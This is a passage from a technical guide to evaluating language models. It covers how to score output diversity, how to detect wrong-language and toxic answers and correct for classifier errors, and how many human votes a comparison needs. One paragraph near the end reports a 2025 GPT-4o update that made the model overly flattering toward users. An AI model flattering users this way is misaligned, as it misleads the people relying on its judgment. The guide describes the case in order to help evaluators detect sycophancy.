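The evaluator should also cross-tabulate the two models' refusals. Suppose that, out of 500 prompts, both models refuse 20, A alone refuses 15 and B alone refuses 5. The refusal rates are 7% for A and 5% for B, but the evaluator should also read the 20 prompts that only one model refused and decide which of them deserved an answer.

### Four ways to score diversity

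A diversity score depends on which texts go into it. Computed on a single answer, it can reveal a model stuck repeating one sentence. On fifty answers to the same prompt, it shows whether a user who asks again will get something new. On answers to many different prompts, it reveals stock phrases, such as a compliment at the start of every reply. A model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, and a model with little diversity can still give unusual answers. When Parikh asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a cheese eight times, it answered "gouda" every time, which was not the usual answer among other models.

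*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) separates repetition within one model's outputs from similarity between different models' outputs. Researchers also use diversity to study the effects of training. For example, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, measured the diversity of samples when comparing ways of training models to avoid offensive text.

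**Distinct-n** is the number of different *n*-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences. "The cat sat on the mat" has six words, five of them different, so its distinct-1 is 5/6, or 0.83.

**Self-BLEU** applies the translation metric BLEU to a model's own answers, using one answer as the reference for another. If one answer is "the river of time flows on" and the reference is "the river of time carries us", 4 of the first answer's 6 words also appear in the reference, as do 3 of its 5 two-word sequences, 2 of its 4 three-word sequences and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. BLEU multiplies these four shares and takes the fourth root, which gives 0.51. It also penalises answers shorter than the reference, but these two are equally long. Self-BLEU averages such scores over all the answers, and a high value means low diversity.

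**Compression ratio** measures repetition across a set of answers using a program such as gzip, which saves space by replacing repeated text with short references. The evaluator joins all the answers into one file and divides its original size by its compressed size. A 60-kilobyte file that shrinks to 20 kilobytes has a ratio of 3, and a higher ratio means more repetition. Some writers invert the ratio, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same direction. Gzip matches text against only about the previous 32 kilobytes, so it misses repetition between distant answers, and reordering the answers can change the ratio.

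**Embedding-based variety** is meant to measure differences in meaning rather than wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as vectors and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 for the same direction. Diversity is 1 minus the mean pairwise similarity, so three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

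The Vendi score converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers, from 1 if all *n* answers are identical to *n* if they have nothing in common. The score is *e* raised to the power of the entropy of the similarity table's eigenvalues, after each is divided by *n*. For two answers with a similarity of 0.8, the scaled eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.325 and the score is 1.38.

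Speed also affects the choice of diversity metric. Self-BLEU compares every pair of answers, and 1,000 answers make 499,500 pairs. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses compression ratio because pairwise scores were too slow even for a few hundred texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that compression ratio captures much the same information as other scores based on word sequences, and recommends reporting it with self-BLEU and self-repetition.

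Self-repetition helps find stock phrases across prompts. For each four-word sequence in an answer, the evaluator counts how many other answers contain it, adds up the counts, adds one and takes the natural logarithm. If one sequence appears in five other answers, another in three and the rest in none, the score is ln 9, or about 2.2. The evaluator should also list the most frequent sequences, because a specific phrase such as "that's an excellent question" is easier to act on than a score.

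### Correcting diversity for length

Distinct-n falls as a text gets longer, even if the writing is no more repetitive. Compare these two texts:

- "The cat sat on the mat" has 5 different words out of 6, or 0.83.
- "The cat sat on the mat while the dog slept by the fire" has 10 different words out of 13, or 0.77.

The added part alone has 6 different words out of 7, or 0.86. Neither half is repetitive, but longer English texts have to reuse "the". *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) describes distinct-n as adjusted for length, but the example shows that dividing by the total number of words does not remove the effect of length.

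One correction is to score every window of a fixed length and average the scores. The first text is a single six-word window with a score of 0.83. The second has eight such windows, with 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5 different words. The average is 5.25 out of 6, or 0.88, so the second text no longer looks more repetitive. For real answers the window should be much longer, perhaps 50 words, and the same length for both models.

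Another correction is to cut all the answers to the same length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tried this on six models' summaries of 500 news articles. Before cutting, StableLM had the longest summaries and looked the most repetitive, with a compression ratio of 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama-2. With every summary cut to the length of the shortest one for the same article, StableLM's ratio fell to 2.39 and Llama-2's rose to 2.96, so StableLM's high ratio had mostly been due to length. However, cutting hides repetition near the end of long answers, and adding a model with shorter answers means recalculating everything.

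### Why nonsense can score as diverse

A model that produces gibberish rarely repeats itself, and Zhang, Peng and Bollegala used this fact to test 12 diversity metrics. They had language models write sets of four sentences containing given words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". They then made some sets less varied by adding paraphrases and turned others into gibberish by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words. The table gives average scores for the sets from GPT-4 Turbo, with self-BLEU subtracted from 100 so that higher means more diverse in every column.

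| Sentences | 100 minus self-BLEU | Distinct-4 | Embedding-based variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.5 | 93.0 | 26.8 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 64.2 | 90.9 | 20.0 |
| Nonsensical | 81.0 | 90.3 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary, with words shuffled | 96.8 | 99.9 | 27.6 |

Shuffled sentences got the highest diversity scores on both measures of wording, because random order almost never repeats a four-word sequence. Shuffling affected the embedding measure less, probably because the words stayed the same. But the nonsensical sentences scored by far the highest on it, because sentences about unrelated impossible events differ in meaning.

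The study also checked how often each metric agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. Self-BLEU agreed 73.5% of the time on well-formed sentences from GPT-4 Turbo, but only 27.6% of the time on ruined sentences, which is much worse than guessing. A Vendi score based on embeddings agreed about 80% of the time on both kinds of sentence.

This result may overstate the advantage of embeddings, because the prompt told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity, which favoured metrics whose scores rise less when words are shuffled. On another task, explaining why a false statement makes no sense, self-BLEU and the Vendi score both agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time. GPT-4o matched human judges on 80.6% of a sample of 70 pairs. All the texts were short and in English.

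*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) likewise warns that raw diversity is misleading when many outputs are poor. The evaluator should remove unusable outputs before measuring diversity. Suppose model A writes 50 slogans containing 20 different ideas, of which 12 are usable, and model B writes 50 slogans containing 15 different ideas, all usable. Model A has higher raw diversity, but a marketing team would get more usable ideas from model B.

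### What counts as a high similarity

An embedding similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models, using 100 open-ended requests from real users. The average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between different models was 0.71 to 0.82. The baseline, randomly paired answers from the whole pool, was 0.1 to 0.2.

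Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they share no topic. They took answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because their same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

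Embeddings also respond to style. In a pilot, Parikh used them on free-form answers and found that Ernie 4.5 differed most from the other models. On inspection, the difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When Parikh restricted the models to one-word answers, Ernie 4.5 was in the more conventional half, and none of its answers was unique to it.

For these reasons, the evaluator should read a sample of answers and label the main idea in each. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and 80.5% of the metaphors used a river. This percentage is easier to understand than a similarity score of 0.8.

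### How varied current models are

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for single words, with prompts such as "Name a tree", and counting exact matches. The models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and in 28 categories one word made up at least 80% of the answers. The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked simply to pick a word.

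Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 of the categories. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses on average and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and only their first answers counted. A broader sample of people would probably widen the gap.

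Individual models differ a lot. DeepSeek V3-0324 gave the same word eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor V3.2 did so in only 7. Settings also matter, since 22 of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave more conventional answers by default than with reasoning off. An evaluator who tests one model with reasoning and another without may mistake the effect of the setting for a difference between the models.

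One-word prompts may exaggerate how homogeneous models are in longer writing, but studies of longer texts also find homogeneity. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared text from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with text by human teachers. Asking the models for diversity cut their self-BLEU by 33.6% and their embedding similarity by 28.0%. Even then, they were 66.2% more homogeneous than the teachers on self-BLEU and 27.3% more on embedding similarity.

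It is less clear whether such requests produce new ideas or only new wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of dimensions over which each model's embeddings spread rose by 66%. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this change varied too much across topics to distinguish from chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of any fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

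The result also depends on how many answers the evaluator collects. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics, but very large samples also contained novel poems. Five answers per prompt are enough to show what a typical user will see, but not what a model is capable of. A comparison between two models needs the same number of answers from each, because a larger sample will include more of a model's rare answers.

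### Edit distance between two models' answers

The measurements so far describe each model's answers separately. Edit distance compares them directly. Counting the edits in words and dividing by the length of the longer answer gives a normalised distance from 0 for identical answers to 1. Suppose a user asks when a museum opens:

- Model A: "The museum opens at nine on weekdays."
- Model B: "The museum opens at ten on weekdays."
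- Model C: "On weekdays you can visit the museum from nine."

A and B differ by one substitution in seven words, so their distance is 1/7, or 0.14. Turning A into C takes nine edits, and C has nine words, so their distance is 1, the maximum. Yet A and C give the same information, while A and B contradict each other.

Some pairs of outputs are so alike that raters can only sensibly call them a tie. Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." But the museum example shows why an evaluator should look at the words that differ before predicting a tie, especially if they are numbers, names or "not".

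A large distance predicts much less. Two wedding speeches may have hardly a sentence in common, whether both are good or both are bad. A difference in length also sets a minimum distance. Turning a 100-word answer into a 300-word one takes at least 200 insertions, so the normalised distance can't be below about 0.67, even if the longer answer contains the shorter one word for word.

An evaluator can judge whether the distance between two models' answers is large by comparing it with the distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt. If model A's answers are on average 0.70 away from model B's and 0.68 away from its own second attempts, most of the apparent difference between the models is ordinary variation between attempts.

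## Measuring wrong-language output and toxicity

Detecting wrong-language or toxic answers takes a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Unlike a script that counts words, a classifier sometimes makes mistakes. Wrong-language and toxic answers are usually rare, so even a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

### Correcting a count for classifier errors

Suppose a model answers 1,000 Korean prompts and 10 of the answers are in the wrong language. A classifier flags 90% of wrong-language answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of correct-language answers unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 9 of the 10 wrong-language answers and about 20 of the other 990. The measured rate is 2.9% instead of 1%, and about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

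An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. If *t* is the true rate, the flagged rate is sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*). Solving for *t*, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a 1978 formula called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*t* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01, which matches the true rate of 1%. But the evaluator has to estimate the specificity, and a small error in that estimate makes the result badly wrong. The table applies the formula to the same flagged rate under different assumptions.

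| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 98% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 99% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 97% | −0.1% |

Estimating the specificity to within one point would require checking about 750 answers that are in the right language. The formula also gives no useful estimate if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge that checked AI agents handling transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects. The corrected rate was therefore zero or less, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

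For rare events, reading the flagged answers is usually better than using the formula. Someone who knows Korean can sort 29 of them in a few minutes, then read a random sample of the unflagged ones, as with refusals. The formula is more useful when there are thousands of flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code that applies it and adds a confidence interval.

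Comparing two models is riskier, because the classifier may make different mistakes on each. Suppose model A uses the wrong language in 1% of answers and model B in 2%. Model A uses many English technical terms, so the classifier wrongly flags 3% of its right-language answers and only 1% of B's. The flagged rates are 3.9% for A and 2.8% for B. An evaluator who corrects both with the average specificity of 98% gets 2.1% for A and 0.9% for B, and wrongly concludes that A uses the wrong language more often.

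*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which an LLM judge's error rates differed between two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates ranked the wrong model first, with high apparent confidence. The evaluator should therefore check a sample of each model's outputs.

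### The Language Confusion Benchmark

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for wrong-language answers. It covers 15 languages: nine in Latin script (English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Indonesian and Vietnamese) and six in other scripts. The 2,600 monolingual prompts should be answered in the language they are written in. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and include an instruction to answer in one of the other 14 languages, for example by ending with "Reply in Turkish".

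The benchmark splits each answer into lines and runs fastText, an open-source language identifier, on every line of more than four words. It then checks for stray words in a way that depends on the script. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, it searches for English dictionary words, such as the "would" that one model put in the middle of a Korean sentence. In languages with Latin script, it searches for characters from other scripts, so it detects a Chinese character in a Spanish answer but not a French word in a German one.

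Marchisio and colleagues calculate three scores:

- The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of all answers with no line in the wrong language.
- The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share with no stray words among the answers that passed at line level.
- The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR).

Suppose 92 of 100 answers pass at line level, and 90 of those also pass at word level. The LPR is 92%, the WPR is 90/92 = 97.8%, and the LCPR is 2 × 0.92 × 0.978 / (0.92 + 0.978) = 94.8%, but only 90 of the 100 answers are free of errors. The LCPR is never lower than the share of error-free answers and is usually higher, so the evaluator should report that share as well.

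A WPR means little without the corresponding LPR. Llama 3 70B answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, yet its WPR for Korean was 100% because no answers were left to check for stray words.

Long answers also have more chances to fail. If each line has an independent 1% chance of being in the wrong language, a 5-line answer passes 95% of the time and a 20-line answer 82% of the time. Marchisio and colleagues cut answers off at 100 tokens, but they acknowledge that models that give short answers may still have an advantage. An evaluator can also report the share of lines in the right language, which doesn't penalise length in this way.

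### What the benchmark found in 2024

The table shows the average LPR for five of the models.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Marchisio and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes the Command models. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the jump from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 shows how quickly such figures go out of date.

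On the benchmark, complex prompts led to more language confusion than simple ones, and their length didn't seem to be the reason. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of one set of simple cross-lingual prompts but only 82.1% of the complex ones. Training a base version of Command R to follow instructions using only English examples also increased confusion, lowering its monolingual LPR from 86.2% to 77.8%. When 10% of the examples were in other languages, the LPR rose to 98.3% instead.

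Later work suggests that safety training can have the same effect. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), English-only training cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's share of answers in the prompt's language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A developer who compares a model before and after a safety update should therefore rerun the language check, even if the update had nothing to do with languages.

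Sampling temperature also affects wrong-language output. Command R's monolingual WPR fell from 97.2% at temperature 0 to 86.5% at temperature 1. But a low temperature doesn't fully prevent the problem. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points in Qwen3-8B's output where the language could switch and found that the wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time.

### A score for how scattered the languages are

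A pass rate treats an answer with one stray line the same as an answer in five languages. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed language confusion entropy to capture the difference. If *p* is the share of lines, or words, in a given language, the score is:

*H* = −Σ (1 − *p*) ln *p* over the expected languages − Σ *p* ln *p* over the unexpected ones

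If the answer to a German prompt has 80% of its lines in German and 20% in English, the score is −0.2 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2 = 0.37. If 80% of the lines are in German, 10% in English and 10% in French, the score rises to 0.51, although the share of German is the same.

Across eight models, the line-level score had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the LPR, so the two mostly agree. However, the formula fails in the worst case, when no line is in German, because the German term then contains ln 0, which is infinite. If that term is left out, an answer entirely in English scores 0, the same as one entirely in German. Evaluators who use the entropy score should therefore also use the pass rates.

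### Newer models

Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), but recent studies also cover situations it leaves out. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested what five models do when a user changes language in the middle of a conversation. When the user switched from English to German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic, the models followed 88–99% of the time. When the user switched back to English, they differed widely:

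| Model | Answers in English after the switch |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 0.8% |

Kim and colleagues told three of the models to answer in the language of the latest message, but the instruction had almost no effect. Task accuracy stayed about the same whichever language the models chose. These models understood the language switch without difficulty, and a test with single prompts would have missed the difference between them.

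Small open models still often answer in the wrong language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on every combination of six question languages and six requested answer languages. Human reviewers found that only 61.4% of 972 sampled answers were in the requested language. Another 15.4% were in a different language, 9.5% mixed languages, and most of the rest were too short to tell, such as a single option letter. Compliance was lowest when the requested language was English, at 34.0%, probably because most of those questions were in other languages and the models answered in the question's language.

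Yeom and colleagues also compared the reviewers' labels with an automatic rule that uses scripts and fastText. The rule counted an answer as compliant if at least 75% of its identifiable letters were in the requested language. It agreed with the reviewers 85.6% of the time but rarely detected mixing. The published figures imply that it caught roughly three quarters of the non-compliant answers and wrongly flagged about 8% of the compliant ones. Those errors hardly affect the overall failure rate when 39% of answers fail, but if a better model failed only 1% of the time, a rule with the same error rates would report almost 9%.

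### False alarms in language identification

Many answers contain a second language for good reasons. Japanese writers use English acronyms such as "AI", and Hindi speakers often mix in English words. Linguists call this code-switching, and a user who does it may want the model to do the same. Marchisio and colleagues left capitalised words out of their English dictionary, which avoids flagging most names and acronyms but also misses a stray English word at the start of a sentence. *TLPO* (2026), which tests a training method meant to reduce language confusion, scores models twice, once counting English words as neutral and once counting any unwanted English as an error. An evaluator can do the same to see whether the comparison between two models depends on how English words are counted.

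Code, formulas and web addresses also cause errors in language identification. The benchmark avoids this by leaving out prompts that call for code, mathematics, lists or one-word answers. Evaluators who use real users' prompts can't do that, so their script should remove code blocks, addresses and quotations before identifying the language. If too little text remains, the answer should be classed as "undetermined".

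Closely related languages are harder to tell apart. In the 2024 results, eight models had an average monolingual LPR above 98%, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian, between 92% and 97%. Some of these failures may be false alarms in which fastText misclassified Indonesian as Malay. An Indonesian speaker could check by reading a few dozen flagged lines.

Limiting the number of languages the identifier can choose from also helps. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) notes that GlotLID, one of the broadest identifiers, covers more than 2,000 languages. This breadth is useful for finding rare languages, but each extra label is another possible mistake. *What Language is This?* (2026) warns that when researchers collect web text in a rare language, wrongly labelled lines can outnumber correct ones. If an identifier labels a Spanish answer as Asturian, the evaluator should suspect an identifier error before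 a model error.

### Three ways to summarise toxicity

Toxicity classifiers typically give each text a score from 0 to 1, and researchers summarise the scores in several ways:

- Average toxicity is the mean score of all the answers.
- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among several answers to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one answer at or above a threshold, often 0.5.

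In this invented example, two models answer two prompts four times each.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.96 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40, 0.54 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40, 0.52 |

Either model can look less toxic, depending on the measure and the threshold:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.22 | 0.38 | A |
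| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.58 | 0.53 | B |
| Toxicity probability, threshold 0.5 | 50% | 100% | A |
| Toxicity probability, threshold 0.7 | 50% | 0% | B |

Most of model A's answers have low toxicity scores, but one scored very high, while model B's scores are all moderate. The average is useful for judging typical answers. The maximum may matter more to a developer with millions of users, who will eventually see the rare bad answers too.

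Both the expected maximum and the toxicity probability rise with the number of answers per prompt. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test from 2020, uses 25. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, 22% of prompts will have at least one that does. By the same arithmetic, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers could give a harmless model a toxicity probability of 22%.

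### How reliable the scores are

For most of the past decade, researchers got their toxicity scores from Perspective API, a free online service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and concludes that it was never fit for such a central role.

Jigsaw designed Perspective to find rude comments that might drive people out of an online discussion, so polite but dangerous advice isn't toxic in this sense. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that 70% of people would object, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an artificial collection in which half the texts were toxic. Researchers often didn't report the score above which they counted a text as toxic. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 English words, so it would miss an insult at the end of a long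 answer.

The scores also depend on who is writing and in what language. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, labelled replies that opposed hate speech as hateful, and missed hatred expressed indirectly. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97, so toxicity scores are not comparable between languages. Even when all the prompts are in Hindi, a model that sometimes answers in English may score as more toxic for that reason alone, so the evaluator should check the language of the answers first.

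A company that hosts a classifier can also change it without notice. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models on HELM, a set of benchmarks. An evaluator should score both models' answers in the same run and never compare a new score with one someone else published earlier.

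Developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. A model trained on the filtered data has an advantage when Perspective scores it, because the filter removed the kind of text that Perspective detects but left in the toxic text that it misses.

### What replaces Perspective API

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will remain active until December 31, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare new classifiers with it.

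No single tool has taken its place. Hartmann and colleagues discuss the main candidates:

| Tool | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | Covers 7 languages against Perspective's 18, and scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free hosted classifier with 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
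| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that follow a written policy | Results depend on the wording of the policy |

Some users are turning to general-purpose language models. Replies on the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, recommend them to people who ask about a replacement. An LLM judge can take the conversation into account, but if a company hosts the model, the problem of silent updates returns.

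An open model is the safer choice for a screen because the evaluator can keep a copy and rerun it later. The evaluator should save the model version, the full policy or prompt, the threshold and the individual scores. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible.

### When a flag needs a human reader

A wrong-language answer is often a defect even if raters like it. A customer who writes in Portuguese and gets an answer in Polish probably can't read it. Anyone who knows both languages can check whether an answer was flagged correctly. A preference vote might hide the problem, since a Portuguese rater who also reads English may vote for a well-written English answer that many customers couldn't use.

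The evaluator should still record whether a wrong-language answer was otherwise correct. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added an irrelevant Hindi sentence to English questions and found 148 cases in which Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without the sentence but switched script when it was added. In 120 of them, the answer was still right. A scoring program that checked for the exact English answer counted these as factual errors, which raised the apparent error rate from 47% to 71%. In those cases, the developer needs to fix the model's choice of language, not its knowledge.

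Some cases need a judgment about what the user wanted. A person learning Korean may want English explanations, and Kim and colleagues note that someone who changes language mid-conversation may or may not want the model to switch too. An evaluator can leave these cases out of the defect count and ask users about them.

Most toxicity flags fall on acceptable answers, because users often have good reasons to ask for offensive text. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 2,000 answers from model A and 18 of 2,000 from model B. Two readers who don't know which model wrote which answer go through all 48. They find that 24 of A's flagged answers quote abuse the user had asked about and 6 insult someone. Of B's 18, 14 are insults. Model A has more flags but fewer insults, which are what the developer is worried about.

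The readers should know the dialects and communities involved, because outsiders may misread a reclaimed slur just as the classifier does. They should also check some answers with low toxicity scores, since classifiers miss hatred that contains no offensive words. If readers disagree about an answer, the evaluator should record the disagreement rather than force a single label, because users will probably disagree about it too.

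## Deciding whether a human study is worth running, and on which prompts

After screening two models' answers, the evaluator has four options.

| Next step | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a defect, then screen again | A model fails a clear requirement and someone can fix it | Model A answers 8% of Korean prompts in English |
| Run a targeted study | The differences or the risks lie in particular prompts or languages | The models differ mainly on coding prompts |
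| Run a general study | A decision depends on which model people prefer overall | Two chat models have no obvious defects |
| Run no study | No affordable result could change the decision | Model B costs more than the developer can pay |

It makes sense to repair a defect before collecting votes, because the repair may change other answers and make votes on the old ones out of date. The defect may also come from the evaluator's own settings. Kreutzer and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers that Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B generated at temperature 1. They later noticed that Qwen gave better answers at lower temperatures and repeated the comparison in four languages. The table shows Aya's win rate minus Qwen's in percentage points, with ties kept in the total.

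| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +49.4 | +54.6 | +79.0 |
| Persian | +18.4 | +42.8 | +81.2 |
| Japanese | −10.0 | −3.3 | +42.6 |
| Portuguese | −12.0 | −15.2 | +19.0 |

Aya looked clearly better than Qwen in Japanese and Portuguese at temperature 1, but Qwen led in both languages at temperature 0. Human raters might well have agreed with GPT-4o about the temperature-1 answers, but the evaluator would have paid them to compare the models at a setting that handicapped Qwen. Repeating fifty prompts at a second temperature would have been a cheap way to find the problem.

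A targeted study is useful when the screen shows where the models differ. If model A's answers to coding prompts are twice as long as model B's and their other answers are similar, the developer mostly needs votes on coding prompts. It also makes sense to target prompts where mistakes could cause serious harm, such as questions about medicines, even if both models score the same on the automatic metrics there.

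A general study uses prompts in the proportions that users send them. It can be worth running even if the screen finds no difference, because people may strongly prefer one of two models that look alike on every automatic metric.

Whether to skip a human study depends on the decision it would inform. A developer who can only afford model A, or who has ruled out model B for failing a fixed requirement, gains nothing from votes on which is better. If the budget covers only 50 comparisons, a study also won't help a developer who cares about small differences. If a software update leaves 95% of the answers unchanged word for word, someone can read the other 5% instead of running a study.

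### Why similar signals do not show equal quality

Suppose a user asks how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets an adult can take in a day. Model A answers "no more than eight" and model B answers "no more than eighteen". The answers have the same length, format and language, and neither contains toxic language, but taking eighteen tablets could kill someone.

Gehrmann and colleagues point out that even quality metrics that compare a text with a human-written one can miss an error like this. Counts of words and list items are even less likely to detect it. They can also miss poor reasoning, since a wrong proof may have as many steps as a correct one.

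Flattery is harder still, because praising a bad business plan takes no more words than criticising it. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a 2025 update that made GPT-4o too eager to please its users. Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so a preference study might have missed the problem too. An evaluator worried about flattery needs prompts on which the user is wrong and a count of how often the model agrees.

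Automatic benchmarks can also understate a difference that people notice. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. Human raters reported drops in performance of about 16%, and the paper concludes that automatic metrics severely underestimated them.

Similar signals still help interpret a later study. If two models write equally long answers with similar formatting and one wins 60% of the votes, length and formatting probably aren't the reason.

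### How many votes a study needs

If raters have no preference, the win rate among *n* decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties, will vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. In a two-sided 5% test, the evaluator declares a winner if the result is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of getting that far, the true win rate has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. If *d* is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, then:

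*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√*n*, so *n* = (1.4/*d*)²

For a true win rate of 55%, *d* is 0.05 and the study needs (1.4/0.05)² = 784 decisive votes. For 60% it needs 196, because doubling *d* divides the number of votes by four. Lee's figure of about 730 votes for a 56% win rate corresponds to 90% power. At 80% power, it would be about 544.

Ties increase the number of comparisons a study needs. In the 2024 Chatbot Arena data that Kreutzer and colleagues analysed, between 27% and 43% of votes were ties, depending on the language. Across the six most common languages, the average tie rate rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024, which they take as a sign that the models were getting closer in quality. With 35% ties, getting 784 decisive votes requires 784/0.65, or about 1,207 comparisons. With 27% ties it would require about 1,074, and with 43% about 1,376. Since tie rates vary so much between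 studies, the evaluator should estimate the rate from a pilot of perhaps 50 comparisons.

Each comparison of two chat answers costs $0.80, assuming that it takes 3 minutes and that raters earn $16 an hour, as they did in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. Zouhar and colleagues report that raters spent less than 10 seconds on three-word translations and more than 3 minutes on some longer ones.

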